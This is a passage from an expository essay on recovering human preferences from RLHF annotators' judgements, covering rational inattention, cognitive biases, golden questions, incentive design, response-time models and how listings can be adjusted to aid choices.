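All of this assumes that annotators try to pick the better answer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer who sees only a person's behaviour can infer about her preferences without this assumption. They describe the person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases.

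Any reward then fits any behaviour, because some planner connects the two. A person who takes an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and plan well. She may instead want to get wet but plan so badly that she does the opposite of what she should. Or she may want nothing and carry an umbrella out of habit. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does next. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system which acted on the wrong explanation could do very badly. Whatever the system did, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits her behaviour.

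Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and adding "she wants nothing" to a description of that behaviour takes hardly any extra code. A realistic account of her wants and biases takes more. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so an account in which she wants the opposite is nearly as simple as the true one. This part of the argument is less formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply.

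Rational inattention is one such assumption, because it allows only planners that make the best use of costly attention. For example, NIAS rules out the possibility that the employee who picks the better insurance plan 75% of the time actually wants the worse one. Whichever plan she picked was probably the better one, so someone who wanted the worse plan would have switched.

The restriction is testable, since a person's choices can violate NIAS or NIAC. But even if her choices satisfy both conditions, the observer cannot rule out a perverse planner that produces the same choices. The model also does not resolve the ambiguities described earlier, such as the scale of utility.

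Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider theories of this kind, which explain biases as the best use of limited thinking. They object that these theories are extremely hard to work out in practice and assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution. The second objection applies less to rational inattention, which starts from the person's own utility and beliefs. The first is harder to answer, because in the earlier experiments some people misjudged their own attention, and attention costs took quite different forms across people.

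### Evidence from annotators

People make some mistakes even when they are paying attention. In a well-known psychology example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most annotators make the same mistake, a reward model trained on their judgements will score the wrong answer higher, however many the developer collects.

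*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by changing how much each judgement counts. The Bradley–Terry rule can include a multiplier on the reward gap, which plays the role of $1/\lambda$. Developers usually hold it fixed, but Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that a bias influenced each judgement, and lower the multiplier when the model rates this as very likely. The rating takes into account the annotator's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids the trap in Linda's case keeps full weight.

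They tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. At that rate, the reward model favours the right answer only if each biased judgement counts for less than a third as much as an unbiased one. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method needs a judge that can already recognise the bias, so the normative assumption is built into the judge. Because the labels were simulated, we also can't tell from these tests how well the method would work on real annotators' mistakes.

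Annotators also differ in how much they try. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that the standard model treats all annotators as alike, although they may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Xing found large differences even in a simple laboratory task, where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference in angle on the log odds of choosing one bar over the other varied sixfold between people, though this could reflect eyesight as well as effort.

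The form of low effort matters too. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator reads some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. Suppose she reads 80% of them. The Bradley–Terry rule would then estimate a true score gap of 1 as 0.78 and a gap of 4 as 2.05, because she sometimes guesses even on the most obvious pairs. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying all the scores by a constant could not correct them.

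### Collecting judgements that reveal attention

Xing proves that judgements alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, because for any proposed rewards and any values of $\lambda$, some set of defaults fits the data exactly. A developer therefore has to collect other data as well, and the earlier results on identification suggest which kinds.

**Items with known answers**, where the developer already knows which answer is better, show how accurate an annotator is. From her accuracy and the size of the bonus for a right answer, the developer can estimate her $\lambda$. The developer can also use pairs of equally good answers. If one answer is just a padded version of the other, any preference for it reveals her default for length. Matějka and McKay similarly used states in which two actions lead to the same outcome.

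Suitable items are hard to find. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend questions that have clear answers and look like all the others. They picked the pairs that a reward model was most certain about and tested them on 90 online annotators. Those who got all of these questions right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who got one wrong. The difference was smaller when the check was an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option", which is easy to spot.

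However, pairs that a reward model is sure about probably differ in ways that are easy to see. They can show whether an annotator is trying, but not whether she would find a hidden flaw. And if the reward model already favours long answers, it may select pairs in which the longer answer wins. Having experts plant subtle errors in good answers would be safer, but their time is expensive.

**Varied pay** shows how attention responds to incentives. On items with known answers, the developer can estimate the cost of attention by varying the bonus, as in the polygon experiment. The developer can also learn about the other items, provided that annotators cannot tell which items count towards the bonus. If a 52% majority grows to 70% when the bonus rises, one answer was better and annotators had not looked hard enough. If the majority stays at 52%, the answers may be close in quality, or the difference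 may be too hard to find for any reasonable bonus to help.

Bonuses cost money, and annotators adapt to them. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that if a bonus depends on passing a test, annotators reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. The developer then does worse than if it could observe effort directly, and this loss shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that if pay instead rises in proportion to measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of four.

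**Varying the reading difficulty** can distinguish a default from a real difference in value. The developer shows some annotators plain answers and others the same answers with reading aids, such as highlighted claims with links to the evidence. Because only the aids differ, they are a shifter that changes attention costs but not rewards.

Suppose items with known answers put $\lambda$ at 2 without help and 0.5 with it. On a new pair, annotators prefer the longer answer 62% of the time without help and 27% of the time with it. The log odds are 0.5 and −1. If the default is $d$ and the longer answer is better by $g$, then

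$$d + \frac{g}{2} = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad d + 2g = -1,$$

so $g$ is −1 and $d$ is 1. The longer answer is worse by a full unit, although most annotators without help preferred it.

This calculation assumes that help leaves the default unchanged. Under the Shannon cost, annotators who expect help may rely less on length, so the developer should measure the default separately in each condition, using equally good answers. Help takes work to prepare, and it mustn't hint at which answer to prefer.

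**Random order** makes it possible to separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of the answer itself, with almost no extra work. If annotators pick an answer 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log odds are 1 and 0. When the answer comes first, its position contributes 0.5 to the log odds and the answer itself contributes the other 0.5. Shuffling the items over a session also prevents tiredness from affecting some topics more than others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the concern that working conditions can shift the same annotator's labels, and that the shift may carry over into the reward model. But shuffling doesn't remove a tendency to pick the longer answer by default, because that answer is longer in either position.

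**Repeated judgements** help to distinguish disagreement from carelessness. If annotators split evenly on a pair because their tastes differ, each should give the same answer when asked again. If they are choosing at random, they will repeat their answers only half the time. An annotator who has a settled view on every pair but reads only 80% of them, and guesses on the rest, will repeat her answer 82% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues favour checks of this kind over comparison with an expert, who may simply have different tastes. But each repeat uses up a judgement that could have covered a new pair, annotators may remember their earlier answers, and someone who always picks the longer answer will look perfectly consistent.

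**Response times** reveal whether an annotator was hasty or undecided. In the *drift-diffusion model*, which is common in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold of $a$ for one answer or $-a$ for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at an average speed $\mu$. Her log odds of choosing that answer are $2a\mu$, and her average response time is $(a/\mu)\tanh(a\mu)$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule if the times are ignored.

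Suppose two annotators both pick the better answer 73% of the time, but one takes four times as long as the other. Under the model, the faster one gathers evidence twice as quickly and stops at half the threshold. Their judgements alone could not have shown this difference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes that reward models cannot always adapt to new people from judgements alone, but can with response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate annotators' average preference when the developer cannot link each individual's records together. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), response times also helped economists predict how people choose between earlier and later rewards.

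In the task with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculates that a single response time carries 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, while a single choice carries almost none. That is still very little, and response times would be much noisier if people were reading two long answers instead of looking at two bars.

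A developer also can't distinguish a hidden difference from a small one using response times alone, because both slow the drift. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster decisions as a sign of stronger preferences, which is reasonable only when the comparisons are about equally easy to read. Response times take almost no effort to record, but a developer who suspects hidden flaws also needs to vary how hard the comparisons are to read.

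### Whose utility, and before or after the effort?

Even a developer who could recover everything would have to decide whether the system should maximise people's gross payoff or their net payoff. If an assistant picks an insurance plan for the employee, she doesn't have to read anything, so it should pick the plan with the higher gross payoff. Suppose instead that it writes a comparison of the plans for her to study, which raises her accuracy from 75% to 80% but takes an extra 10 dollars' worth of effort. A system trained on gross payoff would give her the comparison because it raises her gross payoff by 5.50 dollars, even though it lowers her net payoff by 4.50 dollars.

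Xing defines the target as the evaluation the developer wants annotators to apply once they have taken in all the relevant information. This target leaves out the cost of attention. It is sensible for factual accuracy but less clearly right for the length of an answer, because a user who has to read the answer benefits from a shorter one.

The annotator's stakes may also differ from the user's. Suppose an annotator earns a dollar for each right answer, and that $\lambda$ is 50 cents when one answer contains a spelling mistake and 2 dollars when one contains a wrong dose of medicine. Her log odds are 2 for the spelling mistake and 0.5 for the dose, so the Bradley–Terry rule rates the spelling mistake as four times as bad. She earns the same bonus for finding either flaw, so her log odds differ only because one flaw is easier to find, regardless of how much each would matter to a patient. Paying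 her more for every right answer wouldn't fix this, because both log odds would rise in the same proportion.

The developer could learn how much the two flaws matter by pointing out both and asking people to choose between an answer with one and an answer with the other. This avoids the problem of hidden differences, but the people choosing must still care about the consequences as a user would, and a paid annotator may not.

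### Improving what people see without estimating utility

In some settings, a designer can help people without recovering their utilities at all. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, considers people who must learn both what the options are and which one suits them. A website, for example, can decide how often each kind of insurance plan appears in its listings. Let $\phi(x)$ be the share of listings that show plan $x$, and $p(x)$ the share of people who choose it. In Engh's model, the cost of finding the right kind of plan among the listings is

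$$\eta\lambda \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{\phi(x)},$$

where $\eta$ is the price of this search relative to the price of learning which plan suits one's circumstances. The cost is zero if people choose each plan exactly as often as they come across it.

Engh proves that moving the listings towards the observed choices makes people better off, unless the two already match. If people kept choosing as before, they would get the same gross payoff with less searching, and they will change their behaviour only if doing so makes them even better off. The designer needs to know only how often each plan appears and how often people choose it.

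Engh's rule can promote a better option even when most people choose a worse one. Suppose a worse plan fills 80% of the listings and a better one fills 20%, and the better plan's advantage is large enough to double its odds of being chosen. People then choose the worse plan 67% of the time, so a system that ranked plans by popularity would put it first. Engh's rule compares that 67% with the plan's 80% share of the listings and shows the plan less often. If the website matches each plan's share of the listings to its share of these choices, people will choose each plan half the time. After another such update, they will choose the better plan 67% of the time.

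The guarantee covers net payoff and assumes that people already divide their attention in the best way. Bronchetti and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that assumption. If people choose a plan because they wrongly believe a familiar insurer is safer, the rule can make the mistake more common. Matching the listings to average choices may also hide the plans that suit a minority with unusual needs.
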